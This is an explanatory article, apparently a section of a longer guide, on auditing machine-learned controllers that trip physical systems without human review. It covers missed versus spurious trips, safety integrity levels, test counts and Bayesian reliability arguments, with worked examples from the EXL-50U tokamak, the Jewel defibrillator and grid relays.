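# Auditing machine-learned controllers that trip or shut down physical systems without human review

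## What a learned protective controller is and how it acts

A protective function detects a dangerous condition in a physical system and acts before the damage spreads. It needs a sensor, which measures something such as the current in a power line; a decision rule, which uses the measurement to decide whether to act; and an actuator, which opens a circuit breaker, applies a brake or releases a gas. The protected object may be a transformer, the wall of a fusion device or a patient's heart. Engineers call the protective action a trip. For most of the field's history, the decision rule has compared one measured quantity with a fixed number. For instance, an overcurrent relay opens its breaker when the current stays above a set value, and does so sooner when the current is larger.

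A learned protective controller replaces that rule with a trained classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, here "hazard" and "no hazard". During training, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers so that its outputs match the labels on a large set of recorded or simulated examples as closely as possible. In service, the classifier receives live sensor signals, and its output starts the trip directly. An advisory system may use the same classifier, but it displays the output on a screen and an operator decides what to do.

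*Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by a working group of the relaying committee (PSRC) of the engineering society IEEE, describes practically every relay as already a two-class classifier. Engineers pick a feature of the current or voltage and use physics, system studies and experience to set the threshold between "fault" and "no fault". A machine-learned classifier differs in that an algorithm sets this boundary from data, often in terms of transformed quantities that no longer relate directly to the physics. An auditor can expect a relay engineer to give a reason for a setting, but for a trained network the auditor gets a training record instead.

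### Why engineers want one, and why nobody can review its trips

Much of the interest comes from power grids. Solar farms, batteries and many wind turbines feed the grid through electronic converters called inverters. In a short circuit, a rotating generator drives a large current into the fault, and overcurrent relays depend on that surge. An inverter must limit its current or risk damaging its own hardware. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Challenges, Industry Practice, and Research Opportunities for Protection of IBR-Rich Systems* (IBR means inverter-based resource) that a high share of inverters can therefore defeat protection that relies on the size of the current, which is the usual kind on local distribution networks. Separately, a fault at the far end of a line should open only the nearest breaker, but current from a generator along the way can push the next breaker upstream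 over its setting too. Ross and colleagues add that this typically happens only at very high levels of local generation.

Other hazards have no simple signature. A high-impedance fault, such as a fallen conductor on dry ground, may draw too little current to trip an overcurrent relay. It leaves traces in the high-frequency part of the signal, but PSRC notes that circuit laws applied to simplified models cannot relate those traces to the fault's location or severity. A classifier can learn the pattern from examples without such a model.

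Protection engineers disagree about when to use learned methods. PSRC asks anyone who proposes a learned replacement for a working relay why a classifier that uses the same features as the relay would do better, and why one that uses abstract features with no transparent link to the physics would work where physics-based methods failed. The working group favours adding learned methods where physical models are imprecise or absent, and objects to replacing proven methods just because they occasionally fail. Ross and colleagues doubt that purely data-driven protection will scale economically, since it takes extensive design studies and fits poorly with established test practice. They are more favourable to random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees, as a way to design features that engineers can still inspect. The case for a learned controller is therefore good where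 no adequate rule exists, but rather weak elsewhere.

In either case, events happen too fast for a person to review the decision. On a transmission line, the relay opens the faulted phase and recloses it, typically within a second. Tokamaks are ring-shaped machines that confine hot plasma for fusion research, and in present-day ones the plasma can lose its heat in about a millisecond, according to *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A person needs roughly a fifth of a second just to react to a light. People can examine the controller beforehand, when they choose its data, test it and set its threshold, and can examine the records afterwards.

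### Two errors and one threshold

A classifier of this kind usually produces a score, often between 0 and 1, that rises as the signals come to resemble the hazardous examples. The threshold is the score above which the controller trips. A missed trip occurs when the hazard is present and the controller doesn't trip, or trips too late to help. A spurious trip, which some papers call a "false trip" or "nuisance trip", occurs when the controller trips and no hazard requires it. Protection engineers use "dependability" for the ability to trip whenever the hazard requires it, and "security" for the ability not to trip at other times, which is unrelated to cybersecurity.

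For a threshold θ, let the true positive rate T(θ) be the share of hazardous events whose score exceeds θ, and let the false positive rate F(θ) be the share of harmless events whose score exceeds θ. The missed-trip rate is 1 − T(θ). Raising θ can never increase T or F, so it can improve security but reduce dependability. Lowering θ does the reverse.

A hypothetical example shows the tradeoff between missed and spurious trips. Five hazardous events reach peak scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, and five harmless ones reach 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. A threshold of 0.5 gives one missed trip and one spurious trip. Raising it to 0.75 gives two missed trips and no spurious ones, while lowering it to 0.25 gives no missed trips and three spurious ones. No threshold eliminates both errors because the two groups of scores overlap, and separating them requires a better classifier or better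 signals.

If the score climbs as the hazard approaches, a higher threshold also delays the trip, and a trip that comes too late counts as missed. PSRC describes a similar trade-off in ordinary relays, where more secure relays tend to be slower or less sensitive and faster relays tend to operate falsely more often. Where to set the threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error, so the choice should follow from the failure targets rather than the training algorithm.

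### The EXL-50U tokamak

EXL-50U, a compact tokamak developed by the Chinese company ENN, has the whole chain from sensor to actuator. In April 2025 it ran at a plasma current of about one million amperes. At such currents a disruption, the sudden loss of magnetic confinement, can damage the machine. The plasma first dumps its heat on the wall (the thermal quench). Then its current collapses (the current quench), and strong electromagnetic forces act on the structure. To limit the damage, a fast valve releases a gas such as neon into the plasma, a method called massive gas injection. The gas radiates the heat over a wide area, so less of it strikes any one spot. The injection also ends the discharge (a single run of the machine), so a spurious trip cuts an experiment short.

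The classifier takes eight signals: radiation from the core and from the lower edge of the plasma, core density, the plasma current and its reference value, the current in the toroidal field coils, and the vertical and horizontal position of the plasma. Hardware samples each signal 200,000 times a second, averages the samples in groups of twenty, and writes the result to a memory that several computers share over optical fibre. Every millisecond, a server reads the data, runs the network, and writes a disruption probability back to the shared memory. The central control system compares that probability with the threshold and commands the gas valve to open if the probability is higher.

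Zhou and colleagues chose the eight signals partly because they were available in real time. The magnetic signal of a locked mode, a disturbance that has stopped rotating with the plasma, was not yet available, so the classifier works without one of the best-known warning signs. Early fixed-threshold systems on other tokamaks monitored that signal.

The network is a temporal convolutional network, and its input is a window of the last 20 ms of all eight signals. Its basic operation is a weighted sum of three samples from the present and the past:

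y(t) = w₀x(t) + w₁x(t − d) + w₂x(t − 2d)

Training sets the weights w. The network has three successive blocks of two such layers each, with the spacing d set to 1, 2 and 4 ms in turn. Together the six layers span 1 + 4 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 29 samples, which covers the whole window at one sample per millisecond. After each block, an attention module multiplies the network's internal channels by learned weights to strengthen informative channels and damp noisy ones. A version without this module found about as many disruptions but raised markedly more false alarms.

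The data set contained 802 earlier discharges, 537 of which ended in disruption. Zhou and colleagues excluded discharges with a plasma current below 150,000 amperes and those that staff had marked invalid. They cut the remaining 802 into overlapping 20 ms windows, trained on 589 discharges and used the other 213 for validation and to set the alarm rule. They also plotted T against F on the validation set over all thresholds, requiring a warning at least 15 ms before disruption. The area under that curve was 0.924, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

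Then they applied the rule unchanged to 160 later discharges, with the network running live. It gave timely warning of 42 disruptions and missed 9, a true positive rate of 82.4%. It also raised an alarm in 18 of the 109 discharges that did not disrupt, a false positive rate of 16.5%. A warning less than 15 ms before the disruption counted as a miss, which is right for a protective function.

The controller computed commands fast enough. Across 10,000 measurements from ten discharges, the time from signal acquisition to command exceeded 1 ms only three times, each time slightly. But those measurements begin 200 ms into operation, and the network software ran more slowly before then, while it was still initialising. Zhou and colleagues propose warming up the model before each experiment, and an auditor would want to see that step in the operating procedure.

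To choose between network designs, Zhou and colleagues shuffled all 802 discharges at random, split them into five groups, and tested a model on each group after training it on the other four. The chosen design had a true positive rate of 84.1% and a false positive rate of 7.2%. In the later live discharges, the true positive rate barely changed, but the false positive rate more than doubled. Zhou and colleagues caution that shuffling generally gives more favourable results because it puts discharges from the same operating period into both training and test sets. A controller in service always operates in a later period than the one it was trained on, so the live figure is the one to use. Shuffling may not explain the whole gap, because the models and perhaps the alarm rules differed between the two tests.

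It is much less clear whether the network has ever fired the gas valve. Zhou and colleagues show only one injection, in discharge 14814, which is outside the tested range of 14036 to 14790, and they do not attribute its trigger to the network. The injection is live evidence that the valve works. The valve received its command at 395 ms, and the thermal quench began about 5 ms later and the current quench about 13 ms after the command. The 5 ms figure is approximate because the temperature used to date the thermal quench is measured only every 20 ms.

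Judging from the test counts, the valve may have been disconnected during the 160 discharges. The team classed 18 of them as false alarms because no disruption followed. If those alarms had released the gas, it would probably have caused a quench, as it did in discharge 14814, and the team would have been unlikely to count the discharges as normal. The most likely explanation is shadow operation, in which a classifier runs on live data but its output is recorded instead of being sent to the actuator. The published evidence shows that EXL-50U has a live predictor and a working valve, but it doesn't document a trip in which the predictor triggered the valve.

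### What share of the alarms is true

Operators see alarms, not rates, and the share of alarms that are true depends on how often the hazard occurs. If a fraction p of discharges would disrupt, that share is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

If 20 of 100 discharges would disrupt, the controller at its EXL-50U rates raises about 16 true alarms (0.824 × 20) and about 13 false ones (0.165 × 80), so only about 55% of its alarms are true. The share was higher in the live test, 42 of 60 or 70%, because nearly a third of those discharges disrupted. If only 5 in 100 would disrupt, about 4 alarms would be true and 16 false.

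The classifier is the same in all three cases, but a larger share of its trips are spurious as the plant gets safer. This is a serious problem for power grids and other systems where demands, the events that require the protective function to act, are rare compared with the hours of normal running. A false positive rate that a fusion laboratory can tolerate would be unacceptable in these systems.

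### Where learned models already act

Fusion experiments have gone furthest in letting a model trip a machine. *Real-time prediction of high-density EAST disruptions using random forest*, by Hu, Rea and colleagues, describes a predictor on the Chinese tokamak EAST that first ran alongside the control system without acting. In dedicated experiments during the 2019–2020 campaign, its alarm triggered the injection of neon, and Hu and colleagues report that the gas mitigated the damage. This predictor is a learned protective controller in the full sense and was tested live, though under conditions the experimenters had arranged. Zhou and colleagues report that on J-TEXT, also in China, a neural network closes the gas supply valve when it predicts a disruption from excessive density, and that the Korean machine KSTAR has connected real-time prediction to mitigation. For JET in Britain and DIII-D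 in the United States, they report live predictions and warning times but no trips started by the model.

The Jewel, a defibrillator that patients wear as a patch, is a commercial example from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on 30 April 2025. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025), a random forest labels each segment of several seconds of heart signal as shockable or not. After a set number of shockable segments in a row, the device sounds an alarm, analyses the rhythm further, waits another eight seconds and delivers the shock, unless the patient presses a button to defer it. No clinician reviews the decision. The designers intend the shock to go ahead when the patient is unconscious from cardiac arrest and cannot press the button.

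On recorded rhythms, the Jewel's classifier recognised 99.5% of 203 samples of coarse ventricular fibrillation, the main lethal rhythm, and did not call for a shock in any of 135 samples of normal rhythm. For a live trial with 290 patients in the main analysis, FDA reports 0.357 inappropriate shocks per 100 patient-months, with an upper confidence limit of 1.527, below the permitted 2.0. Nine patients received an appropriate shock, and eight of those shocks succeeded. The trial therefore provides much more evidence about spurious trips than about missed ones.

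Learned protection for power grids is still mostly a research subject. PSRC found one neural network inside a commercial relay product, and it does not trip anything. After the relay has opened one phase of a line, the network estimates whether a residual arc is still burning, which affects when the line can safely reclose. It has nine neurons, and its output is one weighted vote among several conventional criteria, so a mistake by the network alone should do little harm. In a later summary, PSRC called widespread deployment "still at a very early stage". The research literature is nonetheless large. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) covered 119 studies and found high accuracy on simulated data but too little validation under real conditions. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and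 colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory report on transmission and distribution companies, lists autonomous protection among the high-consequence uses that may need a fallback and provision for manual operation.

### The questions an audit has to answer

An auditor who meets such a controller needs answers to the following:

- How often may it miss a demand, how often may it trip without one, and how many tests would it take to show that it meets both limits?
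- What can it physically do when it is wrong, and what other protection remains if it fails to act?
- Do its error rates come from simulated, recorded or live events, and from a later period than its training data?
- Can anyone prove that a small disturbance of the inputs will not reverse its output?
- Can an engineer establish why a particular trip happened?
- Who may block, defer or override it, and do they have time to?
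- Which standards and regulators govern it, and what evidence do they accept?
- After a wrong or missed trip, which records survive, and who examines them?
- Who notices when operating conditions drift away from the training data, and who approves a retrained model or a new threshold?

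## Setting failure targets and counting the tests they require

An auditor needs two targets to judge a controller's error rates: the largest tolerable probability of missing a demand and the largest tolerable number of spurious trips per year. The first target depends on how often the hazard arises and how bad an accident would be. The second depends on what a needless trip costs and whether it could hurt anyone.

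### From a hazard to two numbers

If every missed trip leads to an accident, then

accident rate = demand rate × PFD

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the protective function fails when a demand occurs. A hypothetical transformer that develops an internal fault about once in ten years has a demand rate of 0.1 per year. If its owner will accept losing it through a missed trip no more than once in 10,000 years, the PFD can be at most 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001.

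The 0.001 target covers the whole chain from sensor to actuator. When the components' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) are small, the chain's PFD is roughly their sum. If an auditor allots half the target to the sensor and the breaker, the classifier's PFD can be at most 0.0005, or one missed demand in 2,000.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four bands of required reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). The measure is the probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) when demands come no more than once a year, and dangerous failures per hour when demands are more frequent or the function is in continuous use.

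| SIL | PFD (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The transformer's target lies on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The EXL-50U predictor missed 9 of 51 disruptions in its live test, a failure rate too high even for SIL 1, the lowest band. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports two targets for the British nuclear plant Sizewell B: 10⁻³ for the software-based primary protection system and 10⁻⁴ for the hardwired secondary system. Multiplying them gives a combined target of 10⁻⁷, which is valid only if the two systems fail independently.

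A function that runs continuously, such as flight control, has no separate demands to count. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, therefore recommend a failure rate for systems that actively control a dangerous process, and probability of failure on demand (PFD) for systems that act only when something else has gone wrong. The best-known rate is the civil aviation requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

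No comparable table exists for spurious trips, so each plant needs its own target. The limit for the Jewel defibrillator, 2.0 inappropriate shocks per 100 patient-months, is equivalent to one shock in about four years of wear. Suppose the transformer's owner accepts one needless disconnection in 20 years, or 0.05 per year.

### When tripping also does harm

Stopping a conveyor belt hurts nobody, so its owner can set a low trip threshold that catches nearly every hazard and accept the production lost to spurious trips. Other systems have no safe state to fall back on. When a power line trips needlessly, its load moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload and trip in turn. A car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind, and an aircraft in flight cannot safely switch everything off.

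In such plants the auditor has to weigh both errors on the same scale. Let D be the demand rate, M(θ) the missed-trip probability at threshold θ, S(θ) the number of spurious trips per year, and c the harm of a missed trip as a multiple of the harm of a spurious one. The yearly harm is then

H(θ) = c × D × M(θ) + S(θ)

Suppose demands come once every ten years. A low threshold misses one demand in 1,000 and causes one spurious trip a year, while a high threshold misses one in 100 and causes one spurious trip a century. If a missed trip does 100 times the harm of a spurious one, the expected annual harm H, in units of one spurious trip, is 1.01 for the low threshold and 0.11 for the high one. The high threshold is therefore safer here, even though it misses ten times as many demands. The low threshold is better only when a missed trip does more than 1,100 times the harm of a spurious one.

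A spurious trip that can injure someone is also a dangerous failure. Because it can happen at any time, the auditor should hold it to the hourly column of the table. The transformer's target of 0.05 spurious trips per year comes to 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only SIL 1. If needless disconnections endangered people, the owner might need to make that target ten or a hundred times stricter.

### A decision every 2.5 milliseconds

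Published error rates are usually per window of signal. In *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90 kV double-circuit line. Each detector made a decision every 2.5 ms, using the last 20 ms of signal. The team set each threshold so that at most 0.1% of decisions on fault-free validation windows were false trips.

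A detector that makes a decision every 2.5 ms makes 400 a second, or about 1.26 × 10¹⁰ a year. A false rate of 0.1% sounds strict, but it would produce 12.6 million false trip signals a year. If every false decision caused its own trip, meeting the transformer's target of 0.05 per year would require a false rate of about 4 × 10⁻¹² per decision. Oelhaf and colleagues chose each threshold on about 320,000 fault-free windows. A single error among those is a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, almost 800,000 times the required rate, so a test of that size is too small to check the target.

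The number of actual trips would be lower, because false decisions come in bursts. Neighbouring windows share 17.5 of their 20 ms, so a disturbance that causes one false decision will probably cause another at the next window, and the breaker opens only once per burst. Oelhaf and colleagues therefore also counted by episode, which is one second of simulation containing one fault. After the fault had cleared, their best detector, an ensemble of decision trees, raised false trips in 0.138% of windows, but 11.3% of episodes contained at least one. Their window counts imply roughly 160 decisions per episode after clearing. If the errors had been independent, about 20% of episodes would have contained a false trip, so the affected episodes must have averaged about two each.

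The same detector raised a false trip before the fault in 0.011% of episodes, or about one episode in each pass through the data. Each episode has less than a second of quiet running before its fault, and a year has 31.5 million seconds, so a simple extrapolation gives more than 3,000 false trips a year. The true figure could be far lower or higher, because the estimate rests on about one episode and because quiet seconds on a real line resemble one another more than separate simulations do. The simulations also contain no switching operations or transformer energisation, ordinary events that might look like faults.

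Designers can suppress isolated errors by requiring a call for a trip in N of the last M decisions. The Jewel does something like this when it waits for several shockable segments in a row. If errors are independent with probability p, the chance that at least N of M decisions are false is

Σ C(M, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = N to M

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions out of M. For p = 0.001, a rule of three out of three brings the false rate down to 10⁻⁹, about 13 a year, and three out of five gives about 10⁻⁸, or 126 a year.

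Correlation removes most of that benefit. Let λ be the probability that a false decision follows another false decision. The probability of three in a row is then pλ², which is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ when λ = 0.5. The rule therefore lowers the false rate by a factor of four, compared with a factor of a million if the decisions were independent. An auditor should ask for results measured with the complete trip logic on continuous signals, and reject any figure calculated from the window rate. Oelhaf and colleagues did not test such logic, though they point out that their recorded decision sequences would allow it.

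The rule also delays real trips. Waiting for two more decisions adds 5 ms to a detector's median delay of 1.3 ms. The rule can also cause missed trips if the output flickers during a fault. The weakest trained detector, a linear model, stopped signaling the fault while it was still present in 11.1% of the episodes it had detected.

### How many tests without a failure

Missed trips are easier to count, because the unit is the demand. A controller with true PFD p passes n independent demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep the chance of passing a controller that bad to 5%, the tester needs

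n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

demands without a failure, which is close to 3/p. If the test may include one failure, n must satisfy (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

| PFD to show | Demands with no failure | Demands with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

People often call this "95% confidence". As Salako and Zhao explain, it means that software with a PFD worse than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean that the PFD has a 95% probability of being below the limit. Calculating that probability would require some belief about the PFD before the test.

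Allowing for one failure raises the required number of demands by a little under 60%, but only if the tester planned for it beforehand. Suppose a tester plans 299 demands, sees one failure and then continues to 473. A controller with a PFD of exactly 0.01 would pass this two-stage procedure 7.6% of the time, above the 5% that 95% confidence allows. Auditors should therefore ask to see the test plan as well as the result. The Jewel's classifier missed one of 203 recorded samples of coarse ventricular fibrillation, which by the same calculation supports a miss rate of no more than 2.3% at 95% confidence. That evidence would fit SIL 1 but not SIL 2, even before considering the rest of the device.

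Developers usually respond to a failure by repairing the fault and restarting the test. According to Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Littlewood and Wright showed that it is more cautious to count the failure and assume that the repair changed nothing. In their example, a tester who starts by treating every probability of failure on demand (PFD) as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure to expect a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46. If one failure occurs, the tester needs 9,229 demands in total.

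Even this may be too generous for a learned controller, because retraining adjusts weights that affect every decision, whereas a programmer can repair one line of code and leave the rest alone. The new model may fail on demands that the old one handled correctly. The auditor should treat the retrained model as untested and test it on new demands, since the failed case has probably gone into the training data.

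If spurious trips occur at random, showing with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher than r per year takes 3/r years of operation without one. The transformer's target of 0.05 per year needs 60 transformer-years, so an owner with 100 similar transformers could collect the evidence in about seven months of shadow operation. The missed-trip target of 0.0005 per demand needs 5,990 demands without a miss. The same 100 transformers produce ten demands a year, so a live test would take 599 years, and the evidence has to come mainly from simulation and archives.

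### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for the first failure of a single specimen would take 1.14 million years on average, and even 10,000 specimens running side by side would need 114 years. They also convert the target into a failure probability per input. For K inputs per hour, a flight of t hours and a permitted failure probability P,

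p = −ln(1 − P) / (Kt)

At ten inputs a second, p is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Some engineers hoped to predict reliability from the improvement that each repair brings, but this can require impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from an earlier experiment, in which successive repairs lowered one program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. They extrapolated that the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years. The method is even less suitable for trained classifiers, because retraining doesn't remove faults one by one.

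In Butler and Finelli's calculation, the expected test time is proportional to the number of inputs the system handles per hour, so functions that rarely have to act need much less testing. At a tenth of a second per test, the expected time falls from 1.14 million years for ten inputs a second to 1.3 years for one input a day. Butler and Finelli set the low-rate case aside because real-time systems seldom work so slowly, but it applies to a protective function if only demands count as inputs. A classifier may decide 400 times a second and still face a real fault only once in ten years. It is therefore feasible to test a target probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001 in a simulator, but not an extremely low hourly rate of dangerous spurious trips.

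Littlewood and Strigini arrived at a similar limit with Bayesian inference, which combines a belief held before the test (the prior) with the test results. For an observer who starts out ignorant, the chance that a system runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, an observer without a strong prior should put the chance of another 1,000 at 50%. To expect a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours, that observer needs 10⁹ failure-free hours of testing. A strong prior can shorten the test, but someone who requires a median of a million hours and tests for only a thousand must essentially have believed in the million from the start. A developer's track record helps only a little. By the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2), a company whose last nine products all met their targets has a 91% chance of success with the tenth, assuming all ten are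 comparable.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that their earlier paper set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what anyone can demonstrate, as other writers later claimed. They say the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford, and that cheap computing has moved it. Once simulated tests are plentiful, they say, the main doubts concern the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each response was correct. For a learned controller the oracle is usually a set of labels, and running more tests against those labels will not expose errors in them.

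### Conservative Bayesian inference

The usual reply to these limits is that engineers usually have other evidence, such as design reviews, proofs and experience with similar systems. But they can seldom express all of it as one exact prior. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the PFD is below 0.001. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic prediction.

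Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use a single belief, the probability p₀ that the software has no relevant faults at all. If it does have faults, let q be its PFD. The chance of surviving n independent demands is

p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − q)ⁿ

The first term doesn't shrink however large n becomes. Nobody knows q, so the assessor takes the worst value. After k demands without failure, the chance of surviving m more is at least

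min over q of [p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − q)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] / [p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − q)ᵏ]

With p₀ = 0.9 and 1,000 successful demands, the chance of surviving the next 1,000 is at least 97.4%. The worst case is a controller that fails about once in 1,400 demands, because it would pass the test fairly often but still be likely to fail soon afterwards. With p₀ = 0.5, the chance is at least 83%, compared with 50% for an observer who began by treating every PFD as equally likely.

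Rushby and colleagues use this to explain how aviation can certify software that nobody could test for as long as a fleet will fly. The certifier only needs to be confident about the first six months of operation, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then provides evidence for the next six with a larger fleet, and so on. The owner of a learned controller could expand its use in the same way, provided that the model stays frozen and the new sites resemble the old ones.

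A p₀ above zero is hard to justify for a classifier. A programmer can sometimes argue that a short program contains no faults, since it either matches its specification or doesn't. But a classifier's two classes often overlap, and its developers normally report an error rate above zero. If p₀ = 0, the guaranteed chance of survival in the formula is also zero, however many demands have succeeded. A single failure has the same effect even for ordinary software, because it proves that the software has a fault, and q could then be anything up to 1.

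An assessor can avoid this collapse by stating beliefs about ranges of PFD instead. Salako and Muhammad derive the worst case for any number of ranges, with or without failures. They repeat the example of 46 future demands but keep only three probabilities from the prior in which every PFD is equally likely, namely that the PFD is below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, or above 10⁻⁴. Cautious reasoning from these weaker beliefs requires more tests than the simple Bayesian calculation, with 46,861 demands instead of 4,602 if there is no failure and 52,320 instead of 9,229 if there is one. If the boundary between the upper two ranges moves from 10⁻⁴ to anything above roughly 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, no amount of further testing can support the claim after one failure.

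All these calculations treat the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao drop that assumption with a model in which a failure follows another failure with probability λ. For a PFD of x, the chance of passing n tests is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

When λ = x, the tests are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. When λ = 1, every test gives the same result as the first, so the chance of passing all n tests is 1 − x for any n. A controller with a PFD slightly above 10⁻⁴ would then have a probability just under 0.9999 of passing a million tests.

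They assumed an assessor who gives a 5% probability to such positive correlation. As successful tests accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence in a PFD below 10⁻⁴ rises, then falls towards zero. It falls because a good controller with a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁵ has less than a 1% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, while a bad controller that meets the same easy test repeatedly will nearly always pass. A flawless record of that length is therefore better evidence of a poor test than of a good controller. The extreme case λ = 1 is unlikely to be literally true of any test programme, so the eventual fall to zero should not be read as a forecast. But the warning about correlated tests is hard to dismiss for a model tested on thousands of variations from one simulator.

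### Which demands the tests represent

A frozen classifier doesn't wear out. Given the same input, it normally makes the same decision, so chance enters only through the demands it happens to meet. If kind i makes up a share wᵢ of the demands in service, and the classifier misses a share mᵢ of that kind, then

PFD = Σ wᵢmᵢ

The weights depend on the plant, so the same classifier can have a different PFD on another line. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software in general. They say that test cases must be statistically representative of use, and that nobody knows how to convert reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another.

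On the simulated 90 kV line, the tree-based detector called for a trip within 40 ms in all 8,618 episodes whose fault lasted long enough to count. Oelhaf and colleagues used cross-validation, training five copies of the detector and testing each on a different fifth of the data. Each copy was therefore tested on about 1,724 faults, which supports a PFD below 0.0017, or SIL 2. Treating all 8,618 episodes as independent demands on one controller would overstate the evidence, giving a PFD below 0.00035, which is within SIL 3.

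Even the weaker figure applies only to faults like those in the simulation, which all had a resistance of 10 ohms or less and were measured with ideal, perfectly synchronised signals. A fault through a conductor lying on dry ground can have a far higher resistance. If such faults made up 1% of the demands on a real line and the detector missed half of them, they alone would add 0.005 to the PFD, ten times the transformer classifier's allowance. Testing more low-resistance faults would not reveal these misses.

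An auditor can partly solve this problem by counting tests separately for each kind of demand and weighting each kind by its frequency in the plant's own fault records. Rare kinds need fewer tests than their danger might suggest because they contribute less to the PFD. If a kind makes up 1% of demands, the classifier can miss up to 1% of them without adding more than 0.0001 to the PFD. Showing this takes 299 successful tests, which must differ from one another as real events do. For kinds of demand that nobody has recorded or thought to simulate, the auditor has no tests to count and must rely on whatever protection remains when the classifier fails.

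## Limiting what the classifier can do by system design

How engineers connect a classifier to the actuator determines what protection remains when the classifier fails. A model whose failure is almost harmless in one circuit can be the plant's only protection in another, so an auditor should read the trip logic before the test results.

### Four ways to connect a classifier

A model needs the least trust when it only advises a conventional function that decides whether to trip. Vogt, Brosinsky and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which an AI system chooses the settings of protective relays, and they propose criteria it must meet before moving from offline development to supervised online operation. The relays still trip by a fixed rule, but a bad setting affects every decision until someone corrects it. Changing a setting trades false trips for missed trips, or the reverse, as moving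 a threshold does.

Incorrect settings are already a major cause of misoperations (missed, slow or needless trips). They caused 41% of those on the western North American grid in 2024, while failed relays caused 14%, according to the *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) from WECC, the regional reliability council. An auditor should therefore ask for fixed limits on what the model may set, so that even its worst output stays within a range that engineers have checked.

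In a parallel arrangement, the classifier and the conventional function can each cause a trip on their own. This reduces missed trips but increases spurious ones, because a false detection by either is enough to cause a trip. The classifier cannot block the relay, so adding it leaves the existing protection intact. The arrangement suits hazards for which no adequate rule exists, such as high-impedance faults.

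A permissive arrangement trips only when the classifier and the relay agree, which reduces spurious trips but increases missed ones. It also defeats the purpose of installing a classifier for its sensitivity, since the relay will never confirm a fault it cannot detect. Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues (2011), engineers at a relay manufacturer, warn of the same problem among conventional relays in *Line Protection*. If two of three voting relays cannot detect a high-resistance fault, the third cannot clear it.

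If the classifier replaces the conventional trip function, it alone determines the rates of missed and spurious trips. Both rates may be lower than before, but nothing else will trip the system if the classifier misses a condition that requires it, and an operator with an override can seldom act in time. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, classifies such roles by usage level.

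### What a vote gains

Suppose that each channel misses a fraction p of demands, and that a fraction β of its misses come from a cause that defeats every channel at once. The chance that two channels both miss is then approximately

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

and the chance that at least one of them misses is 2p minus that amount. For channels that each miss 1% of demands, the results are as follows.

| Trip rule | Missed demands, independent channels | Missed demands, 10% of failures shared |
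|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two may trip | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Both must agree | 1.99% | 1.89% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.12% |

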